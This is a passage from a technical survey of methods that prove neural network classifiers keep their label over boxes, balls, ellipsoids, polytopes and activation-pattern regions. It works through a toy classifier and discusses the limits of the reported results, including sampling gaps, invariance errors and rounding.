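| MNIST, 20 | 183 | 65 | 21 |
| Traffic signs, 20 | 518 | 345 | 26 |
| MNIST, 100 | 243 | 146 | 48 |
| Traffic signs, 100 | 688 | 477 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 468 | 198 | 14 |

FaVeX is up to 16 times as fast as testing in groups, and most of the gain comes from the fast search for counterexamples. On the larger traffic-sign network, reusing earlier proofs cuts the time from 477 to 275 seconds, and the new counterexample search cuts it further to 55 seconds.

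De Palma and colleagues also changed the ranking. For each pixel, they compute a lower bound on the margin when only that pixel changes by up to ε, and they release the pixels with the highest bounds first. On the smaller traffic-sign network, this leaves 352 pixels fixed, compared with 737 for the original VeriX ranking and 357 for that of VeriX+. The original ranking is based on a much larger change to each pixel than the ±0.05 allowed in the proof, which may be why it leaves so many pixels fixed.

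All of these networks are tiny. On a convolutional network with 230,000 ReLUs, the verifier often reaches its 60-second limit without deciding whether a pixel can vary. The usual rule then fixes that pixel. On three MNIST images with ε = 0.25, FaVeX with this rule took four hours per image, left 452 of the 784 pixels fixed, and found no counterexamples. De Palma and colleagues therefore let undecided pixels vary in all later tests. Any later proof also covers the smaller box in which the undecided pixels are fixed, so the result stays sound. The larger test region makes counterexamples easier to find, and the time fell to 74 minutes. About 457 pixels stayed fixed, 207 of them with a counterexample and 249 undecided.

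The free-or-fixed search is a poor way to find a large box. With 327 free pixels, the average width is 0.21 before domain limits. The same network was trained for robustness at ε = 0.2, and on any image where it achieves that, the uniform box has an average width of 0.4. The free-or-fixed search finds which pixels can change by a given amount, and it cannot choose a slightly smaller change in every pixel instead.

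### Boxes tested only on samples

Dandl and colleagues, whose boxes explain decisions such as a credit rating, call the classifier only on individual points, so their methods work for any model, including one whose weights are secret. The methods either shrink a large box or grow a small one. One shrinking method, MaxBox, branches on each sample with a different prediction, trying every way to exclude it by moving a single side. Another, PRIM, peels thin slices off the box, then pastes slices back on wherever all the samples keep the label. The growing method, MAIRE, moves the sides by gradient ascent on a smooth approximation of the number of samples in the box.

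They first vary each feature alone until the prediction changes, and prove that every valid box lies within the resulting ranges. For the toy classifier, these ranges are [−2, 1] and [−2, 2]. PARADE's loop started from this same box and cut away the part containing the input.

A finite sample can miss a region with another label inside the box, and it can fail to show that a side has room to grow. 60% of MaxBox's boxes were maximal when judged on the training data used in the search, but only 6% were when judged on 1,000 new points per input. A final round of peeling and pasting on fresh samples raised this to 41%, but it also increased the number of calls to the classifier from 184 to about 56,000. Each call runs the model only once, so this still takes far less computation than thousands of proofs. However, Dandl and colleagues acknowledge that a box may still contain other predictions.

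Wrong labels tend to be in a box's corners, where few random samples land. The toy box [−2, 0.1] × [−2, 2] is not robust, because the label changes in its two right-hand corners, which make up about 0.12% of its area. A test with 100 random points misses both corners 89% of the time, and one with 1,000 points still misses them 30% of the time.

Dimitrov and colleagues found the same effect in a real network. They used an earlier sampling method to build 24 boxes of rotations, scalings and shears in which the network misclassified 95.5% of sampled images on average. Then they sampled only the corner of each box closest to the original image, a smaller box one tenth as long in each direction. In 14 of the 24 corners, the network misclassified fewer than half of the sampled images, and in 9 it misclassified none.

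## Balls, ellipsoids and polytopes in place of boxes

A box lets each feature range over its whole interval, whatever the other features do. It therefore can't express a limit on the sum of two features, or allow two features to change only together. The toy classifier has limits of this kind. It assigns label A exactly where

x₁ < 1, x₁ + x₂ < 2 and x₁ − x₂ < 2.

Within the domain, these conditions define a hexagon with an area of 11. The largest box, [−2, 0] × [−2, 2], has an area of 8, so it misses 27% of the hexagon. The missed part is all to the right of the input, where the slanted sides are.

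### How much each shape can cover

The table gives the largest area that each shape can have inside the hexagon, and the share of the hexagon it covers.

| Shape | Centre at the input (0, 0) | Centre free to move |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 3.1 (29%) | 7.1 (64%) |
| Uniform box | 4 (36%) | 7.1 (65%) |
| Non-uniform box | 4 (36%) | 8 (73%) |
| Ellipse with axes parallel to the features | 5.4 (49%) | 9.4 (86%) |

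Letting the centre move adds more area here than changing the shape. (A non-uniform box with a free centre is simply an asymmetric box.)

With more features, a box can miss far more of a slanted region. Suppose d features start at 0 and can only rise, and the classifier keeps its label as long as their sum stays below 1. The box with the highest volume lets each feature rise to 1/d. It covers 50% of the region for two features, 22% for three and 0.04% for ten. The loss per feature is milder, since for ten features a box with the same volume as the region would have sides 2.2 times as long as this box's, and this factor stays below 2.72 for any number of features.

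Some regions are not even convex. In the toy classifier, (0.5, 1.9) and (0.5, −1.9) both get label B, but (0.5, 0), halfway between them, gets label A. Any box, ball, ellipsoid or *polytope* (a bounded region with flat sides) that contains two points also contains the straight line between them, so none of these shapes can contain both inputs without including a point labelled A. Covering both inputs while excluding that point takes a union of several regions.

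### A ball that moves away from the boundary

A ball of radius r contains all points within distance r of its centre c. In the maximum norm, a ball is a uniform box. In the Euclidean norm it is round, and in the L1 norm, which adds up the changes in all features, it is an octahedron when there are three features.

The search for a uniform box tests one ε after another. *LEVIS* (final version 2025) instead looks for the nearest counterexample directly, by minimising the distance from c to a point x where the network's output breaks the requirement. Using the MILP encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, a solver can find the true minimum, which is the ball's radius.

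The variant LEVIS-α then moves the centre c. It searches along fixed lines through c for further boundary points, one on each side of c, until it has d pairs, where d is the number of features. The average of all these points becomes the new centre, and the search repeats until the radius stops changing.

For the toy classifier, we use the Euclidean norm and count the edges of the domain as boundaries. The nearest boundary point to (0, 0) is (1, 0), so the radius is 1. The boundary point in the opposite direction is (−2, 0), and those in the perpendicular directions are (0, 2) and (0, −2). The next centre is the average of these four points, (−0.25, 0), where the radius is 1.25. The search then moves to (−0.375, 0) and (−0.4375, 0), and converges to (−0.5, 0) with a radius of 1.5. This is the largest circle in the hexagon, and it touches the boundary on the left and right.

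The final ball might not contain the original input. If the toy search starts from (−1.9, 1.9), it converges to the same circle, whose centre is 2.36 from that input.

According to a theorem in *LEVIS*, the search converges to a ball that touches the boundary in at least two places. The main text states the theorem for any bounded region, but the proof in the appendix assumes the region is convex. The appendix also notes that if a bottleneck joins two convex parts, the centre may jump back and forth forever. Even a ball that touches the boundary in two places may not be the largest, since moving it sideways may give it room to grow.

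### When the nearest counterexample is hard to find

*LEVIS* uses the exact MILP only for networks with fewer than 100 neurons. For image networks, it starts with a problem that has no switches. It writes each neuron's weighted sum y as p − q, where neither p nor q is negative and at least one is zero, so p equals the neuron's output. A nonlinear solver quickly finds a counterexample, but it may be the nearest only among similar points. LEVIS then fixes the state of every neuron with a positive p or q and solves a much smaller MILP, with switches only for neurons where both are zero.

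Suppose the nonlinear solver stops at (1, 1) in the toy classifier, at distance 1.41 from (0, 0). The first neuron is active there, and the second has a weighted sum of zero. Giving the second neuron a switch lets the MILP move along the edge x₁ = 1 to (1, 0), at distance 1 from (0, 0).

If LEVIS fixes a neuron in the wrong state, however, it may miss the nearest counterexample and return a ball large enough to contain it. This is worse than a failed proof. The paper's guarantee of finding the nearest counterexample holds only if the neurons keep their fixed states. In tests on a network with 894 neurons, the error was at most 0.004. A final call to a verifier, like the one that ends Liu and colleagues' search, would rule out balls that contain counterexamples, but LEVIS doesn't include one.

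The shortcut reduced the average time from 10.5 to 1.3 seconds on MNIST, a speedup of 7.8, and from 17.5 to 6.0 seconds on CIFAR-10, a speedup of 2.9. The paper's abstract gives a factor of up to 6, and the abstract on the conference's page for *LEVIS* gives 17.

### One ball or many in a power grid

The main experiments use a network that predicts how much power three generators should produce from the demand at three points of a small standard grid. Its outputs must stay within the generators' limits. Around the normal demand of 125, 90 and 100 megawatts, *LEVIS* finds a radius of 16.2 megawatts in the maximum norm, 28.1 in the Euclidean norm and 47.3 in the L1 norm.

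These radii suggest a slanted boundary. If the limit depended only on total demand, their ratio would be 1 : 1.73 : 3, which is close to the measured 1 : 1.73 : 2.91. A cube touches such a boundary at one corner, while an octahedron touches it with a whole face. The radii give the octahedron about four times the volume of the cube, although the paper describes the cube as the largest of the three shapes. LEVIS uses cubes in its other experiments because neighbouring cubes leave fewer gaps between them.

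Moving the centre made the radius three to nine times as large as those given by two baselines, the exact ball around the original input and a cruder bound based on how fast the network's output can change. The paper reports LEVIS-α only on this three-feature problem. Each iteration needs two boundary points per feature, which would mean 1,568 solver calls for an MNIST image.

A second variant, LEVIS-β, collects many balls. After finding one, it takes a point just inside the ball's surface as a candidate for the next centre. If a known ball contains the candidate, LEVIS-β moves the candidate halfway towards the nearest counterexample in the same direction from the old centre, and repeats this until the candidate is outside all known balls. The new centre still meets the requirement, because it lies between the old centre and the nearest counterexample in that direction.

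In the power grid, one search produced 52 balls with radii from 0.10 to 23.6 and a median of 0.42. A cube with the median radius has about 1/177,000 of the volume of a cube with the largest radius. Small balls cluster near the boundary, so filling in the edges of the region takes many balls and adds little volume. On MNIST, most radii were below 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper doesn't report what share of the region the balls cover in either case.

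### Ellipsoids from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* gives a guarantee without analysing the network's neurons. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and averages the outputs. A new classifier, the *smoothed classifier*, returns the class with the highest average score.

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, let the strength of the noise differ between features. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of the noise in feature i, and let p_A and p_B be the highest and second-highest average scores. The smoothed classifier then keeps its label for every change δ with

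√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²) ≤ r, where r = ½(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. The region is an ellipsoid that extends σᵢr from the input along feature i. If p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then r = 1.28, and noise with σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.25 gives an ellipse with half-lengths of 0.64 and 0.32.

The formula works because averaging over noise prevents the scores from changing abruptly. If we measure each feature in units of σᵢ, moving the input by a distance of 1 changes Φ⁻¹ of any average score by at most 1. The top score can fall while the runner-up rises, so the two can't meet until the input has moved by half the gap between their Φ⁻¹ values.

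The guarantee doesn't apply to the original network, which may give a different label. In the toy classifier, the point (0.98, 0.98) gets label A but lies close to a corner of the hexagon. With σ = 0.5 for both features, only about 39% of its noisy copies get label A, so the smoothed classifier labels it B.

The guarantee is also statistical. Averaging over all possible noise is infeasible, so the method estimates p_A and p_B from a sample. The sample can be misleading and make the region too large, with a small probability that the user can set in advance.

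ANCER chooses the σᵢ separately for each input. It maximises the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's half-lengths, rσᵢ, and requires the ellipsoid to contain the largest ball found with equal noise in all features. Eiras and colleagues' proof also covers slanted ellipsoids, but ANCER keeps the axes parallel to the features to save computation. The table shows results for one training method, averaged over test images, with misclassified images counted as zero.

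| Dataset | Same noise for all inputs | Best equal noise per input | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.722 | 1.117 | 1.772 |
| ImageNet | 1.098 | 1.234 | 1.981 |

ImageNet photographs are large, with about 150,000 input numbers each. ANCER took 2.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 147 seconds per ImageNet image, while fixed noise took 1.6 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 on ImageNet.

These half-lengths cannot be compared directly with the half-widths of a box, because a feature can move by its full half-length only if no other feature moves. The largest box inside an ellipsoid has half-widths equal to the half-lengths divided by √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the value of 1.772 corresponds to a box with a mean half-width of 0.032, or a width of 0.064. MaRVeL's boxes for its fully connected CIFAR-10 network have an average width of 0.047, which is similar,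 although the networks, size measures and guarantees all differ.

Choosing the noise separately for each input also violates the proof's assumption that the noise stays the same throughout the ellipsoid, because a nearby input would get its own noise and so a different smoothed classifier. ANCER therefore stores the regions it has certified and compares new ones with them. In the reported results, it abstains if two regions overlap. Eiras and colleagues found few overlaps, but they note that the results can depend on the order of the inputs and that the running time grows with the number of stored regions.

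### Features that change together

ANCER's ellipsoids still don't reflect how features depend on one another in the data, such as how the number of dependents is related to age in a credit application. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) shapes the region with a matrix Ω and allows all changes δ with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε.

If Ω is diagonal, each feature has its own limit and the region isn't slanted. One of Erdemir and colleagues' rules gives more room to features that are more closely related to the label. Maximising the volume of a robust box does the opposite, giving less room to features with a strong effect on the score. The two differ because Erdemir and colleagues want to model what an attacker would change, while a box search measures how far the features can change without changing the network's label. They can also exclude features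 that an attacker can't change, such as a permission that a malicious phone app needs to work.

To include correlations, they choose Ω so that ‖Ωδ‖ is the *Mahalanobis distance*, √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features. Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. At ε = 1, both can rise by 0.97, but if one rises while the other falls, they can move only 0.22 each. The region is a narrow slanted ellipse. A symmetric box that contains the change (0.97, 0.97) must also contain (0.97, −0.97), so a verifier may reject the box because of a combination that hardly ever occurs.

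Erdemir and colleagues adapted a linear relaxation to these regions and tested it on 1,000 spammers' Twitter accounts, each described by 31 features. At ε = 0.3, the proof succeeded for 35% of the accounts with a uniform region, 77% with the label-based weights and 80% with the Mahalanobis distance. They also adapted randomised smoothing, and its success rate for a network trained against correlated changes rose from 62% with uniform noise to 90% with correlated noise.

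Erdemir and colleagues do not report volumes, so the regions with higher success rates may not be larger, and may even be smaller. Under their formula for the label-based weights, no weight exceeds 1, so the weighted region contains the uniform region for the same ε. That should make it harder to verify, yet its success rate is higher, so the experiment probably used a different scale. A comparison at equal volume would show whether the shape itself helps.

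### The whole region as a union of polytopes

The linear relaxation behind many box searches gives a linear lower bound on the margin against each rival class. The label holds wherever all these bounds are positive, and this region is a polytope whose sides can be slanted. A box search uses only a box inside it, although Dimitrov and colleagues' PARADE has an optional step that returns a polytope.

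Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, use such polytopes to cover as much as possible of a label's *preimage*, the set of all inputs in a given domain that get the label. The polytopes form an *under-approximation*, which means that they lie entirely inside the preimage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, extend the method. Their program, also called PREMAP, works as follows:

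1. Compute the linear bounds over the whole domain, which is a box, and keep the polytope where all of them are positive.
2. Sample points in the domain and adjust the slopes of the relaxation's lower lines so that the polytope contains more of them.
3. Split the domain in two, either at the midpoint of one feature or according to whether one neuron is active.
4. Compute a new polytope for each part, where the relaxation is tighter.
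5. Split the part in which the sample shows the largest uncovered volume, and continue until the polytopes cover a target share of the preimage or the search reaches its limit.

The polytopes don't overlap, and the user can stop at any time with a valid result. For the toy classifier, the relaxation over the whole domain gives m ≥ −2 − x₁, which is never positive there. Splitting on the first neuron, at x₁ + x₂ = 0, gives m ≥ (x₂ − x₁)/2 where the neuron is inactive and m ≥ −(3x₁ + x₂)/2 where it is active. Splitting both parts on the second neuron removes the remaining error.

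| Neurons split | Polytopes | Area proved | Share of the hexagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| First | 2 | 5.3 | 48% |
| Both | 4 | 11 | 100% |

A union can thus cover the whole hexagon, as well as the non-convex region of label B, but it can require too many pieces. Halving a domain once along each of d features gives 2ᵈ parts, and fixing every neuron in a large network also gives far too many. PREMAP is therefore designed to choose splits that add a lot of volume early.

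### From two features to 784

For a network that assigns points in a square to four parking areas, an exact method took almost an hour per area and returned 13 polytopes on average. PREMAP covered 94.5% of the preimage with four polytopes in 1.1 seconds. For nine aircraft-collision networks, the exact method took 106 minutes and returned 131 polytopes on average, while PREMAP covered 91% of the preimage with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds.

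The MNIST tests use a network with six layers of 100 neurons. The domain is a uniform box around an image, and the target is 75% of the preimage in that box.

| ε | Polytopes | Share covered | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2 | 100% | 3 |
| 0.07 | 40 | 76% | 29 |
| 0.08 | 290 | 75% | 218 |
| 0.09 | 563 | 75% | 366 |

Without a step that carries each split's condition through the rest of the proof, coverage at ε = 0.09 was only 17%. In a different test, Zhang and colleagues let a few pixels take any brightness and fixed all the others. For a 4 × 4-pixel patch in the centre of the image, PREMAP produced 678 polytopes in 514 seconds and covered 43%. Although few pixels change, their ranges are so wide that many neurons become unstable.

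In 784 dimensions, the box with ε = 0.06 makes up about 10⁻¹³⁸ of the volume of the box with ε = 0.09, if we ignore the limits on brightness. Polytopes that cover 75% of the larger box's volume could therefore leave out the smaller box entirely, including the image itself. The share of volume they cover measures how much of a domain is safe, but not how far the image can safely change in every direction.

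PREMAP proves that every point in its polytopes gets the label, but it uses samples to estimate the share they cover. For one MNIST box with ε = 0.04, PREMAP took three seconds to produce two polytopes that contained every sampled point, while α,β-CROWN gave no answer after 267 seconds. Even this estimate of 100% doesn't prove that the box is robust, because the sample may have missed a counterexample.

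*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) adds confidence intervals for the volumes. Its program, PREMAP2, also computes tighter bounds and chooses more carefully which neurons to split. PREMAP2 is at least ten times as fast as PREMAP on control tasks and finishes three times as many of the harder patch tests within the time limit. It can handle convolutional networks, which have many more ReLUs than the fully connected networks that PREMAP was limited to.

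### What each shape costs

The shapes differ in what they guarantee, how many features they can handle, and how easily someone can check whether a new input lies inside.

| Region | Guarantee | Most features tested | Checking a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box (MaRVeL) | Proof for the network | 3,072 | Two comparisons per feature |
| One centred ball (LEVIS) | Proof with the exact solver, conditional with the fast one | 3,072 | One distance |
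| Many balls (LEVIS-β) | As for one ball | 784 | One distance per ball |
| Ellipsoid (ANCER) | Statistical, for the smoothed classifier | About 150,000 | One weighted distance |
| Correlation-shaped region | Proof or statistical, depending on the method | 31 | One distance after a matrix multiplication |
| Union of polytopes (PREMAP) | Proof for the region, estimate for its volume | 784 | Several inequalities per polytope |

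Smoothing handles by far the largest inputs because it runs the network without analysing its neurons, but the smoothed classifier needs many runs for each prediction. The amount of computation the other methods need depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on the number of features, except for LEVIS-α, which needs two boundary points per feature in every iteration.

No experiment compares the volumes of all these regions on the same network. Polytopes do best on the toy classifier, but it has only two neurons to split. For a large network, time may run out while a union still leaves much of the region uncovered, as in the patch test.

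A box is the easiest region to interpret. Its interval for age holds as long as the other features stay within their own intervals. In an ellipsoid, the range for age depends on how much the other features have changed. A side of a polytope can involve all 784 pixels of an image, so the range for each pixel depends on the values of the others.

Checking whether an input lies in a union also takes more work. At ε = 0.09, PREMAP's 563 polytopes have at least nine inequalities each, one per rival class. Checking an MNIST image against all of them takes nearly four million multiplications, roughly 30 times as many as running the network. This is still quick for a computer, but too much for a person to check by eye.

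An optimiser can turn a polytope into a box without calling the verifier again, by solving the same kind of linear program that PARADE uses to cut a box.

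## What a proved box says about the network and the input

A box gives each feature its own interval. For image inputs, Liu and colleagues draw the interval widths as a second image, called a *width map*, with one shade per pixel, to show which pixels a network uses. A wide interval means the network tolerates large changes to that pixel, so they infer that the network makes little use of it.

For a linear margin, the box with the highest volume gives the widest intervals to the features that affect the score least, so a wide interval does indicate that a feature has relatively little effect. For other networks, the widths also depend on the verifier and the search.

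### Maps for telling a 1 from a 7

Liu and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, one normally and one adversarially. The maps for the normal network look like noise. In the maps for the adversarially trained network, the intervals are narrow in the upper middle, where a 7 has a horizontal stroke and a 1 does not, and wide along the vertical stroke the digits share. Networks that distinguish 3 from 8 or 1 from 2 gave similar results. Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret.

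The evidence for this is a handful of maps judged by eye. A readable map matches the way people tell the digits apart, but a noisy map could be just as accurate if the network uses pixels in a way people don't recognise.

### How alike the maps are

Liu and colleagues also measured how much the shape of the box changes from one input to another. For every pair of test images, they computed the cosine similarity between the two boxes' half-widths. The similarity is 1 if one box is a scaled copy of the other.

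| Dataset and neurons per layer | Mean, normal | Mean, adversarial | Lowest, normal | Lowest, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 | 0.9548 | 0.9957 | 0.2304 | 0.9155 |
| MNIST, 300 | 0.9774 | 0.9964 | 0.5038 | 0.9104 |
| MNIST, 500 | 0.9874 | 0.9941 | 0.6367 | 0.8920 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1,024 | 0.9805 | 0.9752 | 0.5652 | 0.7166 |
| SVHN, 1,024 | 0.9836 | 0.9952 | 0.7129 | 0.9339 |

Adversarial training raised the lowest similarity in all five comparisons and the mean in four. On Fashion-MNIST the mean fell slightly.

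The similarities are high partly because half-widths are never negative. Liu and colleagues note that two lists of 784 random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average similarity of about 0.75. But the right baseline depends on how uneven the widths are within each box, since two boxes that each have the same width in every dimension have a similarity of exactly 1.

The two-weight model from the third section gives a rough baseline for the MNIST networks with 300 neurons per layer. In that model, their gains over uniform boxes correspond to a ratio of wide to narrow widths of about 3 to 1 after normal training and 29 to 1 after adversarial training. If the wide pixels were in unrelated places for different images, the similarity between boxes would be about 0.80 and 0.53, respectively. The measured means are well above both values, so the boxes share a pattern, and the evidence is much stronger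 for the adversarially trained network.

The more alike the maps are, the less they show about a particular input. If a 3 and an 8 have almost the same map, that map can't explain why the network gave them different labels. Liu and colleagues suggest using the common pattern to rank features independently of any one input, and as a starting shape when searching for a new box.

They also infer that the class boundaries face in only a few directions. Similar widths don't show this, because a symmetric half-width depends on how strongly a feature affects the margin, not on the sign of the effect. In the toy classifier, the boundaries x₁ + x₂ = 2 and x₁ − x₂ = 2 are perpendicular, but either one alone would give both features the same half-width.

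### Why two methods produce different maps

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also drew width maps, each averaged over the boxes of 50 images from different classes. In the maps from the two earlier methods, the background pixels have the widest intervals, while in MaRVeL's maps some object pixels do. They conclude that MaRVeL gives a better picture of the network's robustness. Its boxes are larger, but the comparison does not independently measure which pixels the networks use.

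The verifier could account for some of the disagreement. In the toy classifier, the symmetric box with the largest volume has half-widths (0.5, 1) under the linear relaxation and (1, 1) under the exact verifier. A map based on the relaxation would thus show x₂ as twice as robust as x₁, although their widths are equal under the exact verifier.

The size measure also matters, but it probably can't by itself explain a reversal in which feature gets the wider interval. For the linear margin 2 − x₁ − 4x₂, the largest box is wider in the first feature whether size is measured by volume or by the sum of widths. The choice of measure changes only how much wider it is.

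When there are several maximal boxes, the order of the features by width can reverse from one box to another. One of the toy classifier's two extreme maximal boxes has widths of 3 and 2, and the other has widths of 2 and 4. Averaging over 50 images would remove random differences of this kind, but not a systematic bias in the search toward one kind of box.

MaRVeL's update rule probably creates such a preference. For a pixel with no effect on the margin, only the size term acts. It moves each side outwards at speed 1, so the interval widens at speed 2. For a pixel with twice the average sensitivity, the margin term speeds up the safe side to almost 3. The other side would move inwards, but it starts the search at the input and can't go further. The sensitive pixel's interval therefore initially widens about 1.5 times as fast as the irrelevant pixel's, as long as there is room on the safe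 side.

A feature with a wide interval in one of MaRVeL's boxes can still matter a great deal. In the two-dimensional run, the first feature has the wider interval, 0.813 compared with 0.351, although it can fall by only 0.01. A map of the total widths hides this, while separate maps for increases and decreases would show it.

The limits of the brightness scale may also contribute. If the maps count the part of Liu and colleagues' symmetric intervals that lies below black, the intervals for black background pixels appear up to twice as wide as they should.

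A narrow interval doesn't prove that the network depends on the feature, because the search may have used up the classification margin by widening other features' intervals, or the verifier may have failed to prove a wider box.

### The same label is not always the right label

The proof guarantees that the label stays the same throughout the box, but not that it is correct for every input in the box. For example, if a network gives every input the same label, the largest box around any input is the whole domain.

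*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies the errors that a proof of a constant label can't exclude. In these errors, called *invariance-based* adversarial examples, the input changes so that people see something else, but the network's label stays the same. An ordinary adversarial example is a small change that alters the label although people still see the same thing.

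One study tested an MNIST network proved to label 87% of the test images correctly under any change of up to ε = 0.4 per pixel. The researchers altered images within this limit, some automatically, by searching for images of other digits that came close to the original after a small rotation or shift, and others by hand. They counted an alteration as successful if more than 70% of the people who labelled the image agreed on a new digit, which happened for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the handmade ones. The network's labels matched people's labels on only 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the handmade ones.

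These images were designed to expose the problem, so the percentages don't describe a typical point in the box. But ε = 0.4 is a very large change. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, it can raise black to 0.4 and lower white to 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the contrast. At ε = 0.5, the box around every image contains the same plain grey picture.

A search for the largest box makes this kind of error more likely, because it widens the box until the network's label changes, even if a person would have changed the label long before. For example, if a network wrongly ignores the stroke that turns a 1 into a 7, the search can give those pixels very wide intervals while barely narrowing the others, so the mistake makes the box larger. Looking at some of the most extreme images in the box might reveal the mistake.

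A better measure of distance would help, but finding one is as hard as the original classification task. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a distance always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different ones, copying the label of the nearest known example would give a perfect classifier.

### Inputs that no box reaches

Even if every label in a box is correct, the box may contain hardly any of the inputs that the network will receive in use. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of an MNIST image of a 1. The closest of 6,000 training images of the same digit differs from it by 0.53 in at least one pixel, but there is a counterexample only 0.2 away. No verifier, however precise, could therefore prove a uniform box around the first image that also contains the training image. The conference version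 (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that uniform regions with ε = 0.2 cover none of the MNIST test images.

Non-uniform boxes are more flexible but have a similar problem. Suppose the strokes of two handwritten 1s don't overlap. A box that contains both images must let every pixel in either stroke range from black to white, so it also contains an image with no stroke.

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues define regions of inputs by which neurons are active. An *activation pattern* requires some neurons to be active and others to be inactive, and leaves the rest free. Its region consists of all inputs that put the neurons in the required states. To find a pattern for a digit, they select the neurons that are in the same state for nearly all (for example, 99%) of the training images of that digit. A verifier then tries to prove that the network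 gives every input in the region that digit's label. The region has no central input, and in a network with several layers it need not be convex.

In the toy classifier, the pattern "both neurons inactive" describes the triangle where x₁ ≤ −|x₂|. The margin is 2 throughout the triangle, so the label there is A. Both neurons must be required to be inactive, because dropping either requirement would include points with label B. The triangle has an area of 4, half that of the largest box. A pattern's region can end only where a neuron switches on or off, and in the toy classifier the label changes elsewhere.

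In larger networks, patterns can cover far more data than boxes do. Geng and colleagues' 2022 method produced a provable pattern that covers up to 84% of the MNIST test images. The 2025 version extends the coverage by removing requirements the proof doesn't need. It frees one neuron at a time and leaves it free if the proof still succeeds. The table shows the results for three digits in a network with four layers of 256 neurons.

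| Digit | Neurons required, before and after | Test images covered, before and after | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 and 480 | 71.5% and 98.8% | 751 |
| 1 | 745 and 491 | 70.1% and 98.6% | 745 |
| 4 | 712 and 506 | 75.2% and 97.5% | 712 |

With a limit of five minutes per call, the search for one digit could take more than two and a half days. A faster version frees random groups of neurons. It needs 25 to 33 calls and still covers about 93% of the test images. As with maximal boxes, there can be many patterns from which no requirement can be removed, and the search returns one of them. For VGG-19, a large image network, Geng and colleagues could only estimate patterns, because verifying them was infeasible.

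### What a pattern gives up

A pattern doesn't show how far any pixel can change. Even a tiny change may switch a required neuron and take a covered input out of the region, where the pattern no longer guarantees its label. In the toy classifier, the input (0, 0) is at the tip of the triangle, so almost any move to the right takes it outside.

Checking whether a test image follows the pattern also requires running the network, which already gives the image's label. The proof adds only that every other input with the same pattern gets that label too. Geng and colleagues suggest that a pattern covering all the data of a class could serve as a machine-checkable definition of the class. Judging whether that definition is right again requires knowing the correct labels.

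The 2022 experiments show that a pattern for one digit can include images labeled as another. With the threshold at 99%, 7,815 of the 10,000 MNIST test images followed the pattern of their own digit, but in 24 cases an image followed the pattern of another digit. If the verifier proves such a pattern, it also proves that the network's label for these images differs from the dataset's. The dataset's label may sometimes be wrong. Geng and colleagues show a test image labeled 7 that follows the proved pattern for 1 and could be read as either digit. Stricter patterns exclude more of these cases but cover fewer images. At a threshold of 95%, only one case remained, but coverage fell to 2,924 images.

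If no pattern for a class passes the verifier, the same method can combine a pattern with a uniform box and prove the label only for inputs in the box that follow the pattern. On CIFAR-10, this raised the provable ε by a factor of ten. The guarantee is weaker, however, because an attacker can still look for a counterexample among the inputs in the box that don't follow the pattern.

### Rounding errors at the edge of a box

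For both boxes and patterns, the proof usually ignores rounding in the deployed network. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues point out that parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't solve the problem, because it would still analyse a different function from the one in use. None of the verifiers they tested, including DeepPoly and the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, was sound for every deployment.

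For ordinary networks and fixed regions, the practical risk of false proofs from rounding errors seems small. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a method that proves robustness by bounding how fast the margin can fall with distance. For three networks with ordinary weights, Murray found false proofs only for regions with a radius of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, between 0.14 and 0.3, a search around the test images found none. Most of these images pass the test by an amount much larger than the rounding errors.

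A search for a maximal box uses up exactly this surplus, and Jia and Rinard's misclassified images came from boxes with almost none left.

Liu and colleagues require a worst-case margin of at least δ, which keeps some of the surplus. In the toy classifier, δ = 0.01 reduces the limit for uniform boxes from 1 to 0.995. If the margin is linear and equals M at the input, every side of the highest-volume box shrinks by the fraction δ/M.

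To rule out false proofs, δ has to be larger than any effect of rounding on the margin. Murray derives a bound on this effect from the weights, the number format and the size of the inputs in the region. The bound holds for any order of additions, but it assumes standard rounding rules, which some specialised hardware doesn't follow. If a verifier proves that the real-number margin exceeds this bound throughout a box, the deployed network keeps its label there too, provided the verifier's own calculation is sound.

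The effect of allowing for rounding depends on the task. Murray reports the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. With rounding included, this share fell from 95.4% to 95.2% on MNIST, from 79.5% to 78.5% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network's outputs with a run in higher precision raised the CIFAR-10 share to 27.5%. With 16-bit arithmetic, the bound was so large that no proof succeeded. In a box search, a larger δ would make the boxes narrower, and no box would be possible if δ exceeded the margin at the input.

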